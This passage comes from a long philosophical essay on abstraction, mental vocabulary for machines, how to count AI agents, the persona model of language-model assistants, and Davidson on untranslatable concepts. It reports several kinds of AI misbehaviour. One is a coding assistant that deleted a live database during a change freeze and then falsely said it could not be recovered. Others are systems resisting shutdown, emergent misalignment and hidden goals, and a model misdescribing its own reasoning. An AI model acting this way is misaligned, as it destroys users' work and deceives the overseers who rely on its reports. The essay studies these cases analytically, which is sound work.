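Three players is a very small sample, but other experiments support the main finding. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes one correction. A 1996 review of many experiments found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up there by chance.

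The master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. His chunks came from years of sensible chess, so they helped him less with positions that didn't resemble it.

### Choosing a level

A chess player's chunks still describe the board in terms of pieces and squares. People can also change what they describe, for example by ignoring a computer's circuits and thinking about what it calculates.

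In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system means answering questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and what steps it follows, and the implementation level concerns what physical parts carry out those steps. One of his examples was a cash register, which adds prices. It may do so by adding digits from the right and carrying, using either gears or electronics.

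A cashier can work for years with a description at the computational level, knowing that the register adds but not how. But many computer programs store decimals in binary with a limited number of digits, so when they add 0.1 and 0.2 they get 0.30000000000000004. "It adds" is a good description of such a program until the program has to reject any payment that doesn't equal exactly 0.3, because it will then reject a correct payment made up of 0.1 and 0.2.

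Dennett's levels are ways of predicting what a system will do. *Intentional Systems* (1971) explains them with a chess computer. From the physical stance, we predict the computer's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals and work out what it ought to do.

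A simple chess program might look six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. It adds up the value of the pieces left at the end of each line of play and chooses the line with the best total for itself. A person who adopts the intentional stance needs to know only the rules of chess and that the program is trying to win. If they leave their queen undefended, they can predict that the program will take it, without examining the hundreds of millions of positions it might consider.

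The intentional stance will not predict the program's strangest mistakes. Suppose the program is certain to lose a rook on the sixth move. If it gives up a pawn now, it can force a reply and delay the loss until the eighth move, which it doesn't examine. It therefore gives up the pawn, apparently to save the rook, but the rook is still lost. It may do the same with another pawn next turn. A person who wanted to win and saw the loss coming would not do this. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this behavior the horizon effect.

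Someone using the design stance could predict this mistake from the program's search depth and scoring rule. But predicting every move would take a great deal of calculation, and they would miss a failure caused by an overheating chip. The physical stance covers the chip, but nobody could follow every electron through a game of chess. Dennett later pointed out that even a complete physical prediction would leave something out. Two computers with quite different circuits might both take the queen because it was undefended, and their physical descriptions would not show what they had in common.

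The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a more general method in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008). He defines a level of abstraction as a set of observables, which are variables with a stated meaning and range of values. A wine taster's observables might include colour, sweetness and acidity, while a buyer's might include the maker, vintage and price. The two sets serve different purposes, and neither is more fundamental.

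Floridi's method can settle some arguments about machines. Suppose a chess program never changes during a game but adjusts its scoring rule between games. Someone who observes only the moves of one game will see no learning, while someone who observes its results over a thousand games will see it improve. They can stop arguing once each says what they observed. The method helps less with an unfamiliar mind, because people may not know which variables to observe.

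### Would a bigger brain have better abstractions?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has a theory of why abstraction works. It begins with what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that for many systems, even ones with simple rules, the only general way to find out what will happen is to run the rules step by step.

In one simple system, a long row of white cells has a single black cell in the middle. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. Working out step 1,024 by hand would take days, but there is a shortcut. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two, exactly two cells are black, and they lie that many places to the left and right of the start. A slightly different rule, which Wolfram calls Rule 30, also depends on the cell's own colour. If the left neighbour was white, the cell becomes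 black when at least one of itself and its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when both itself and its right neighbour were white. The colours in the middle column look random, and Wolfram thinks there is no shortcut to them. But regular stripes appear on the left side of the pattern, so even this system is partly predictable.

Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), calls such regularities "pockets of computational reducibility" and argues that brains depend on them. A brain has to turn a huge amount of information into a few decisions, usually without time to simulate the world in detail, so it looks for features that let it predict outcomes without working through every step. Concepts pick out some of these features, and words name some of the concepts. He estimates that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words.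 A neural network can have millions of clusters of internal activity that look like concepts, most of which have no name. Their existence doesn't show that they are useful outside the network or that they match human concepts.

From this he infers that a bigger brain could hold more concepts and follow more deeply nested phrases. It might use one word where we need a sentence, as technical jargon does, though it would take longer to learn all the words. He also suspects that it could reach further up the "tower" of abstractions, in which people build each new concept on earlier ones.

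The figure of 30,000 common words is a useful illustration but a poor measure of what a human brain can hold. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert and colleagues (2016) estimated that an average 20-year-old American speaker of English knows 42,000 words. By the usual estimate, a chess master also remembers about 50,000 patterns of pieces. If learning chess can add that many patterns to an ordinary brain, the number of common words probably depends more on what people need to talk about than on how much they can store.

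Comparisons between animals don't establish the link with brain size either. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times as many as in a human's. Wolfram anticipates this kind of objection by saying we should compare a brain with the amount of sensory input it handles. But nearly 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement, so how a brain is organised must also matter. Artificial neural networks have gained new abilities as they have grown, but developers have usually trained the larger ones on more data too. Many small recent models outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier.

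A mind can also have more concepts without being more abstract. A mind with a separate word for every cloud shape would know more about clouds, but might have less reason to notice what storm clouds have in common. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria described a man with an extraordinary memory who found it hard to grasp the general meaning of a passage, because each word brought up such vivid details. This is only one case, but it suggests that a limited memory can sometimes help people abstract.

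Wolfram's inference is more convincing for working memory than for vocabulary. Someone who could relate six variables at once might notice a regularity that nobody in Halford's experiment could have seen, though people with smaller brains might still be able to understand it. Wolfram points out that people didn't form the concept of universal computation until the twentieth century, but that it is now quite easy to explain. In his experience, people who use his programming language often get used to an abstraction over months or years and then find the next one easier. He thinks some ideas may remain too hard for anything like a brain, whatever its size.

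### When a small description is enough

A good abstraction drops only details that make no difference to the question. For prediction, there is an exact way to say this. Let *x* be the full state of a system, *T*(*x*) its next state, and *f*(*x*) a simplified description of *x*. The description is enough to predict its own future if there is some rule *U* for which

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *U*(*f*(*x*))

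In other words, we get the same answer whether we simplify first and then predict, or predict in full and then simplify.

Suppose the system is a number and each step adds 38. If we keep only the last digit, we can always predict the next last digit. A number ending in 7 will end in 5 after we add 38, whether it was 47 or 9,000,007. If we keep only how many digits the number has, we can't always predict how many it will have next. Adding 38 to 47 gives 85, which still has two digits, but adding 38 to 71 gives 109. Someone who had seen 38 added only to numbers below 60 could believe that adding it to a two-digit number always gives another two-digit number, because that was true in every case they had seen.

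A small mind can reason about a much larger one if the details it ignores don't affect what it wants to predict. For example, a chess player who leaves a queen undefended can predict that a much stronger opponent will take it. Fitting past behaviour isn't enough to show that an abstraction is good, because the past cases may all have been alike in some way that matters.

### When a familiar description stops working

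The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that neuroscientists have to simplify because nobody could understand the brain in full detail. They simplify their experiments as well as their theories, so a theory may work well partly because researchers tested it in simple conditions.

One of Chirimuuta's examples is the visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells there, in anaesthetised cats, that responded strongly to a bar of light at a particular angle. Modelling such a cell as a simple filter for bars predicts its response fairly well when the animal sees bars and stripes, but much less well when it sees natural scenes, where the response also depends on what surrounds the small area the cell covers. Chirimuuta concludes that a simple model's success shows that the model is useful for certain purposes, not that the brain is simple.

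A realist could reply that a model which keeps working in conditions its makers never considered has probably captured something about the brain. Dennett argued similarly in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a more compact description than a full list of the details. This seems right, but the compact description still has to work in the new conditions, and "filter for bars" does so only in part.

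Researchers now apply Marr's levels to language models too. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models at Different Levels of Analysis* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier example at the computational level. McCoy, Yao and colleagues started from the fact that developers first train these models to predict text. They reasoned that a model would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher, and it got 51 per cent right when the decoded sentence was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. Anyone who tried only ordinary sentences would have thought it fair to say that GPT-4 could decode the cipher. OpenAI's later o1 model did much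 better overall, but still had more trouble with unlikely text.

A description can also be right at one level and wrong at another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the 1. That method gives the right answer, but it isn't the one the model used, so anyone who relied on the explanation to predict the model's mistakes would look for the kinds that schoolchildren make.

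The same thing can happen when people describe a machine by its goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program ran to it skilfully, and "it wants the coin" predicted its behaviour well. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The intentional stance was still useful, since "it wants to reach the end" predicted the program's behaviour in both conditions, but watching more of the original levels could not have shown which goal was right.

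People may have to rely on such simplified descriptions even when a more capable mind explains itself. Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could give us a rough version of its thoughts that we would understand, though we might still be like a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". The explanation might be accurate in ordinary cases but leave out a variable that matters in a rare one. We couldn't compare it with the full reasoning, but we could test it by using it to predict what the bigger brain would do in unfamiliar situations.

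## Do our words for minds and agents fit machines?

Ordinary words for mental life are simplified descriptions too, and people made them for humans and other animals. Someone who hears that a program "remembers" a customer will expect it to recognise her next week, because people and dogs would. Whether the program does so depends on how it stores information, which the word "remembers" doesn't describe.

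### Borrowed words

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre think AI got its vocabulary through "conceptual borrowing". Researchers in a new science have things to describe before they have words for them, so they take words from neighbouring fields, and each word keeps some of its old associations. Floridi and Nobre adapted the idea from the jurist Carl Schmitt, who argued in 1922 that the main concepts of modern politics came from theology, with the all-powerful God becoming the all-powerful lawgiver.

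AI researchers took "neuron", "memory", "learning" and "attention" from the sciences of brain and mind. Meanwhile, those sciences were borrowing from computing. Psychologists began to describe people as encoding, storing and retrieving information, and neuroscientists wrote about channels and signal-to-noise ratios. Floridi and Nobre think this causes confusion in both directions, because people now describe machines in psychological terms and minds in computational ones.

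People compared the brain to the latest technology long before computers. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, and that in the nineteenth century Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano whose keys combine into chords. This history is a good reason to treat "the brain is a computer" as a comparison, though it doesn't show how good the comparison is.

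Borrowed words can end up a long way from where they started. In psychology, attention means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing, as when a driver listens for a siren. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, attention is a calculation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The network gives each token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

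*w*₁ = e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + e^(*s*₃) + …)

If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network mixes the information stored for them in those proportions. Human and machine attention both select some information over the rest, so the similarity isn't quite as negligible as Floridi and Nobre suggest. But nothing in the calculation corresponds to effort or alertness, so a model's attention doesn't wander from fatigue.

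"Hallucination" has changed its meaning more than once. Doctors use it for perceiving something that isn't there. Around 2000, computer-vision researchers used "hallucinating" for deliberately adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. By the late 2010s, researchers working on translation and image captions were using it for errors, such as a caption mentioning a chair that wasn't in the picture. After chatbots became popular, people applied it to almost any confident false statement, even when there was no picture or source text to compare it with. The computer scientist Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, notes that a person who hallucinates is presumably thinking, but researchers who say that a model hallucinates do not agree that it thinks.

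Freire and colleagues review several proposed replacements for "hallucination". "Mirage" places the illusion in the user rather than the machine. "Confabulation", from the study of memory disorders, suggests filling a gap without noticing it. "Bullshit", in the philosophers' sense, means speech produced without concern for its truth. These words suggest different causes, which evidence can help to distinguish. For example, Steyvers and colleagues found that models have some information about their own reliability, which fits badly with complete indifference to truth.

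Borrowed words can also lose their old associations. "Alcohol" comes from an Arabic word for a fine powder used as eyeliner. James Watt defined horsepower by measuring the work of horses, but people now use the word without expecting engines to resemble horses. Floridi and Nobre hope that people will one day treat "artificial intelligence" the same way. However, Watt gave horsepower an exact meaning (550 foot-pounds of work per second), and there is no comparable unit for understanding.

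### Names, rules and slogans

John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer project in 1956. Bender says it was a marketing term from the start, because the proposers needed a name that would unite varied problems and appeal to a funder. McCarthy said that he and Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers under the cautious title "Automata Studies", and that he was disappointed to receive papers about automata, so he chose a name that stated the goal. Both accounts could be true, since McCarthy also said the group was trying to get money.

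Bender's more important claim is that the term still doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, match faces and recommend products. The shared name suggests that one flexible system does all of this, but in Bender's view these are separate systems built for separate purposes. That is true of protein predictors and product recommenders, but it is out of date for large language models, since one model can translate a letter, write software and plan an event.

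Freire and colleagues want people to describe particular capacities instead, and they list 21 risks of talking about AI systems as if they were human. The evidence that such language causes these harms is weaker than the list suggests. In one study they cite, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who thought it was conscious were not. But the study did not establish that crediting ChatGPT with these abilities caused people to take its advice. The evidence that language affects blame is stronger, since another study found that describing a system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility between the system and its makers.

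Regulators use the same vocabulary. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys eleven laws, guidelines and policy frameworks relevant to agentic AI, meaning systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, describes such systems as able to "plan, reason, take actions and learn", and warns that one might gain access to more personal data than it needs. Osmond and Jego reply that a system can reach the data only because a developer gave it permission, so regulators should examine those permissions.

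Osmond and Jego's advice about where to look is sensible, but they overstate how strictly a system's instructions and tools limit its purpose. Someone who asks a system to speed up their internet connection has not listed, or even thought of, everything it might try. They also evidently found mental words hard to replace, since they define agentic AI as a system that perceives its context, plans and adapts.

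Institutions can make the opposite mistake in their official language. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, found that the policies of two scientific publishers describe language models as unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking. This broad claim about minds doesn't help an editor decide whether a particular analysis is sound.

### Defining mental words by function

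Many words, such as "valve", describe what a thing does, whatever it is made of. Hearts and bicycle tyres both have valves. Functionalist philosophers say mental words work this way too. On a functional definition, an intention is roughly a state that forms before an action, represents its result and helps bring it about.

One example comes from the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku did addition. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern representing "rabbit" was active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) conclude that the pattern has the essential functions of an intention.

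This justifies saying that the model intended to end the line with "rabbit", as long as we read "intended" narrowly. We expect a person who intends to write a poem to be able to explain why, to feel annoyed if interrupted and to come back to it the next day. The experiment doesn't show that any of this is true of the model. Freire and colleagues are right that describing a model with words like "intended" isn't evidence that the words apply, and they accept such words as shorthand when the speaker makes their scope clear.

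Refusing to use mental words for machines can also mislead people. Wilson mentions an argument that certain models cannot think because their accuracy collapses on very complex problems, but human accuracy also collapses on such problems.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that calling current systems "mere tools" explains less and less of what they do. They cite an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then falsely claimed that nobody could recover the data. Someone who thought of the assistant as an ordinary program might have expected an instruction not to change anything to block all changes, while thinking of it as a system that finds its own steps towards a goal would have given them more reason to check what it was able to delete. Lin similarly argues that "just autocomplete" is a fair description of how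 developers first train a model, but a poor one of a product in which the model's output runs a command and the result goes back in as new input.

It helps to list what a listener would infer from a mental word and check each inference separately. One example is "it remembers me". Lin distinguishes information in the model's weights (the connection strengths set by training) from information in the current conversation and in any separate storage the product adds. If a user mentions her name, it stays in the current conversation, and the product may save it for later ones, but the weights don't change. So "it remembers me" can be true of the product even though it is false of the model.

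### What counts as an agent?

The agents people know best are other people. Each has one body, one continuous history and goals of their own. The police can arrest someone on Tuesday for Monday's burglary because the body, the memory and the motive all belong to the same person.

Ant colonies already fit this picture poorly. Some small ants live in rock crevices, and when their nest breaks, scouts visit new sites and recruit nestmates more quickly to the better ones. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, the colony moves there. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave nest choices to whole colonies and to single ants. Single ants chose worse with eight sites than with two, but colonies coped with both. "The colony chose the better nest" is therefore a useful description, although many of the ants never compared the sites and the colony has no single body.

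The biologist Michael Levin finds goals inside bodies as well. If someone cuts a flatworm into pieces, each piece regrows what is missing and stops when the worm is complete. Levin and his colleagues briefly disrupted the electrical communication between the cells of such pieces, and some grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms without further treatment, the pieces grew two heads again, although their DNA had not changed.

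Levin treats the finished body as a goal of the tissue, because the cells reach it from many starting points and correct deviations from it. He compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal they can pursue. A single cell regulates its own chemistry, a tissue builds a limb, and a person may work for something that will happen after their death. On this view, a human being is made of smaller agents with smaller goals.

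A sceptic could say that "goal" here means only a state that a system returns to, and that a room with a thermostat has one too. Levin accepts that simple regulators belong at the low end of the same scale. The word is useful in his experiments because it suggests changing the target the cells are working towards rather than each cell's behaviour. It doesn't imply that the tissue foresees anything.

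Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take a more radical view. They argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from four conditions that an agent must meet and argue that each depends on an observer's choice. For a thermostat, the choices might be these:

- An agent has a boundary. The observer could draw it around the thermostat alone or include the heater.
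- An agent is the source of its own actions. Either the thermostat or the cold air could count as what turned the heating on, depending on which causes the observer includes.
- An agent has a goal. A working thermostat seems to aim at 20 degrees, but someone could also say that a broken one, stuck at 20, has the goal of staying at 20.
- An agent adapts. The thermostat's output changes with the room, but it always follows the same rule.

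In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent tries to maximise its total reward. Researchers can try to infer an agent's goals by working backwards from its behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. But if every reward is zero, every course of action has the same total, so any behaviour counts as optimal, even that of a rock rolling downhill. To rule this out, researchers have to add a principle, such as preferring goals that are useful for prediction.

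*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, as Abel and colleagues claim, it is a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Physicists have an exact rule for converting one into the other, though, while Abel and colleagues admit that they don't yet have a formal definition of a frame, let alone a proof.

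They also overstate their case by calling the choice of frame arbitrary. In the coin game described earlier, "it wants to reach the end" predicted the program's behaviour on new levels better than "it wants the coin". People choose which descriptions to try, but the program determines how well each one predicts its behaviour.

The paper that objects to frames proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and reserving agency for the highest class. But anyone doing the sorting must first decide where the system begins and ends. That may be the biggest difficulty in classifying a language model, though it is a small one for a thermostat or a flatworm.

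### One model, thousands of conversations

Suppose a company runs one language model on 20 groups of chips, and at noon each group is handling 300 conversations. Of these 6,000 conversations, the model is playing its usual assistant in 4,000, a language tutor called Marta in 1,500, and a detective in a game in 500. The number of agents could be 1, 3, 20 or 6,000, depending on whether we count models, characters, groups of chips or conversations.

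| What we count | Number of agents | Memory | Goals | Whom responsibility points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | What training left behind, and nothing from today | Hard to state, since it may be advising both a tenant and her landlord | The developer, who can retrain the model |
| Running copies | 20 | Temporary data from hundreds of unrelated conversations | A mixture | Whoever runs the data centre |
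| Conversations | 6,000 | The text so far, plus any saved notes | Mostly what this user has asked for | The user and the company offering the service |
| Personas | 3 | A shared character, but no shared record of events | Fairly stable values and habits | Whoever designed the persona |

Counting each set of weights as one AI is simple, but weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and the model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts it well. If we instead count each running copy, a user could switch to a different AI mid-conversation without noticing, because the service may process one message on chips in New York and the next in Texas. An online shopping basket is a helpful comparison, because it stays the same basket whichever server holds it.

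In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers identifies the thing users talk to as the conversation thread. He calls this thread a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him describe its behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, doubts that anything lasts through a conversation except the transcript and the weights, which he thinks are far too little to make a persisting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention calculation also carries information forward from every earlier token. Llama 3 70B, an older model, has 80 layers with eight sets of stored information in each, so a token with 100 others before it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links. Each link carries 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a belief or an intention, such as the plan to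 write "rabbit".

The size of these figures proves less than it seems. When a conversation moves to new chips, the service usually discards the stored numbers and recalculates them from the transcript. The result is almost identical, as Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge, so the transcript and the weights together determined nearly all of it. Their better argument concerns a service switching to a different model mid-conversation. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model would read the same transcript but might plan to end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers still counts one thread.

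A single conversation can also contain more than one persona. If 100 users have talked the assistant into becoming the detective, counting each persona in each conversation gives 6,100 agents instead of 6,000. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both this count and the one that treats a persona as the same individual in all of the model's conversations. They use "persona" only for a stable character that people can recognise again, so a detective improvised for one game might not qualify.

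Some evidence suggests that personas have a basis inside models. Researchers asked three models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, while in another it took 19. In all three, the most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon.

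How we count has practical consequences. Arbel and colleagues consider systems that try to avoid being switched off because they could not otherwise achieve their goals. Ending one of the 6,000 conversations would hardly affect a goal they all shared, but it would completely defeat a goal that belonged to that conversation alone. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly to reduce this kind of behaviour, but the promise will help only if the goals belong to something that survives with the weights.

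Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks in assigning responsibility. The first is tracing an action to a human, which good records could make possible without settling what an AI agent is. The second is telling AI agents apart by their goals, so that a penalty falls on the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this second task with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. But if both are satisfied whenever either gets her way, the law has to punish both.

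Arbel and colleagues want the law to deal with AI agents directly, because humans cannot supervise every decision. That could work only if an agent lasted long enough, and had enough to lose, for a penalty to change its behaviour. They propose human-owned companies, run by AI systems, that could own property and forfeit it. But Marta's 12 o'clock lesson has no property and ends by 12:30. If Marta gives harmful advice, responsibility should fall on the people who designed, sold or deliberately misused her.

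### What is behind the character?

In 2022, an online writer known as Janus described language models as simulators that could produce almost any character. The following year, Shanahan and two colleagues recommended describing a chatbot's behavior as role-play. On both accounts, treating the character as the model's true self was a mistake, because a different prompt could replace a physician with a conspiracy theorist. These ideas suited models that switched characters easily, but developers now put much more work into giving a model one stable character.

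Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), updated the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model that learns to predict text has to learn about the people in it. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model needs to keep track of what David wants. Later training then selects and refines one character, which the researchers call the Assistant. They think we can sensibly ask what the Assistant wants, as we can with David, even if it makes little sense to ask what the network wants.

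Their best evidence comes from training with surprising side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This makes sense if training teaches the model what sort of character the Assistant is, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. If so, the effect should disappear when the user asks for insecure code, since writing it is then just following instructions. It largely did, even though the code was the same.

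Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside a model that had changed in this way and found several patterns linked to misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" pattern had the strongest control over the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model.

The persona account has more trouble explaining errors no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving much harder mathematics. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so writes a scientist who gets it wrong. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be put down to the model's lack of ability. Its supporters would need to say in advance which errors they would explain this way.

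A rival view is that the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. It is usually pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a smiling mask. Marks and colleagues accept that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human-like character, because networks have learned superhuman chess and Go without human examples. The view at the opposite extreme is that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

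There are also possibilities in between. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, but the system as a whole still deceives the user, and studying Alice's honesty would not reveal the deception.

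Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that bears on these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written as if by a user, that promised one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails. One task was among the model's most preferred, such as a simple probability problem, and the other was among its least preferred, such as helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one example, heads led to the preferred task, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. The model showed the same bias across 50 versions of the message, but before its later training it usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

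The Assistant was not speaking, so its preferences had affected text in another person's voice. That counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view, in which the model just predicts what the user would write. But a hidden agent with the same preferences could explain the result, and so could the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters.

Marks and colleagues also report that trained models usually show no coherent goals when their input lacks the usual markings of a chat, which is some evidence against a hidden agent. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without those markings, it continued them as if they were part of a computer file. But an agent that was hiding its goals might show none there either, so this is evidence mainly against an agent that doesn't take care to hide them.

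A better test would be to change the persona and see which goals stay the same. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that found an internal signal of how much a model favours a task. With the usual assistant persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but with an "evil" persona it became strong for the fraudulent email. The persona account predicts this, because the preferences changed with the character. A hidden agent would need a goal that stayed the same under every persona. To find one, researchers could look for an internal pattern that pushes very different characters towards the same outcome, even when that outcome is out of character. They could then check whether removing the pattern stops this effect.

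Nobody has yet found such a pattern in a widely used assistant, but the search may be biased. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of the internal features examined were specific to the model after its later training. They also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret features kept from the earlier training on human text. If so, current methods would tend to find familiar characters even in a model that also contained something stranger.

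## Could a machine have concepts that humans cannot translate?

If a model contained something stranger than its familiar characters, it might also use concepts that no human language can express. In 1973, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for believing in such concepts. He was responding to philosophers and linguists who held that different peoples, or different periods of science, divide up the world in incompatible ways. His argument covers anything that might have a language, though he was not thinking of computers.

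### Davidson's argument

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, assumes that each scheme is associated with a language, and that two groups share a scheme if someone can translate between their languages. A completely different scheme would then belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours, and Davidson asks how we could tell that it was a language.

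Davidson thinks that any language must be something we can translate, but he wants to show this by argument rather than by definition. To hear a noise as a statement, we have to credit the speaker with quite detailed beliefs and intentions. Someone who says that the bridge is unsafe, for example, intentionally presents themselves as believing it. It is hard to see how we could attribute anything so specific to a speaker whose words we couldn't translate.

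Davidson also examines the idea that a scheme "organises" the world or "fits" it. Organising a wardrobe means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in the world. If we can tell which things, we have started to translate. A scheme that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would therefore be mostly true, but we couldn't translate it.

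He doubts that we can make sense of this, because our idea of truth depends on translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must state when each of its sentences is true. For German, one such statement would be "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Without a translation, we couldn't write such a statement for the alien's sentences.

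Davidson then considers languages we can only partly translate. Suppose a friend watches a ketch, a two-masted boat similar to a yawl, sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have misidentified the boat, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. The second explanation is more likely if they had a clear view. We can choose between the explanations only because we assume that the friend is right about most other things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. We need this assumption even more with a stranger. If some disagreement remains, we don't have to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

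But he allows for small mismatches. One language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and we can recognise the gap because speakers of both languages talk about mostly the same objects. His argument therefore counts against a machine whose concepts are all alien, but it doesn't rule out one that shares most of our concepts and has some we lack. People who worry about language models usually have this second kind of machine in mind.

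### Understanding without translating

In *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (1991), the philosopher Howard Sankey objects that we can understand a language without translating it. He points out that translation is a relation between two languages, while understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and bilingual people can follow either of their languages without translating it into the other. We could therefore have excellent grounds for calling something an untranslatable language, because some of us might have learned to speak it.

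Davidson teased the historian Thomas Kuhn for describing supposedly untranslatable theories in modern English. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, replies that an old theory's terms can't be translated into the language of the new theory, which is only a part of English. A historian can still explain the terms using the rest of English. For example, some eighteenth-century chemists thought that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned, and they called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". The modern theory has no phlogiston, so it has no exact equivalent for the phrase.

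Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that some concepts, including those behind honorifics, also can't be translated between living human languages without loss. Korean speakers choose verb endings partly based on their relationship to the listener. An English translator can add "sir" in places, but that doesn't reproduce the system, although foreigners who live in Korea do learn it.

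Sankey grants that if a language can borrow and coin words without limit, then anything a person can think can eventually be said in it. So a machine's concept might have no English equivalent today but gain one later, if people could learn the concept from examples. Experiments can test whether people can learn such concepts; in some, chess grandmasters studied concepts from a chess program.

### Minds that can translate us

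Davidson assumes that if we can't translate another language, its speakers can't translate ours either. He says in a parenthesis that he will neglect "possible asymmetries". The omission matters a great deal for AI because a language model can already translate between dozens of human languages.

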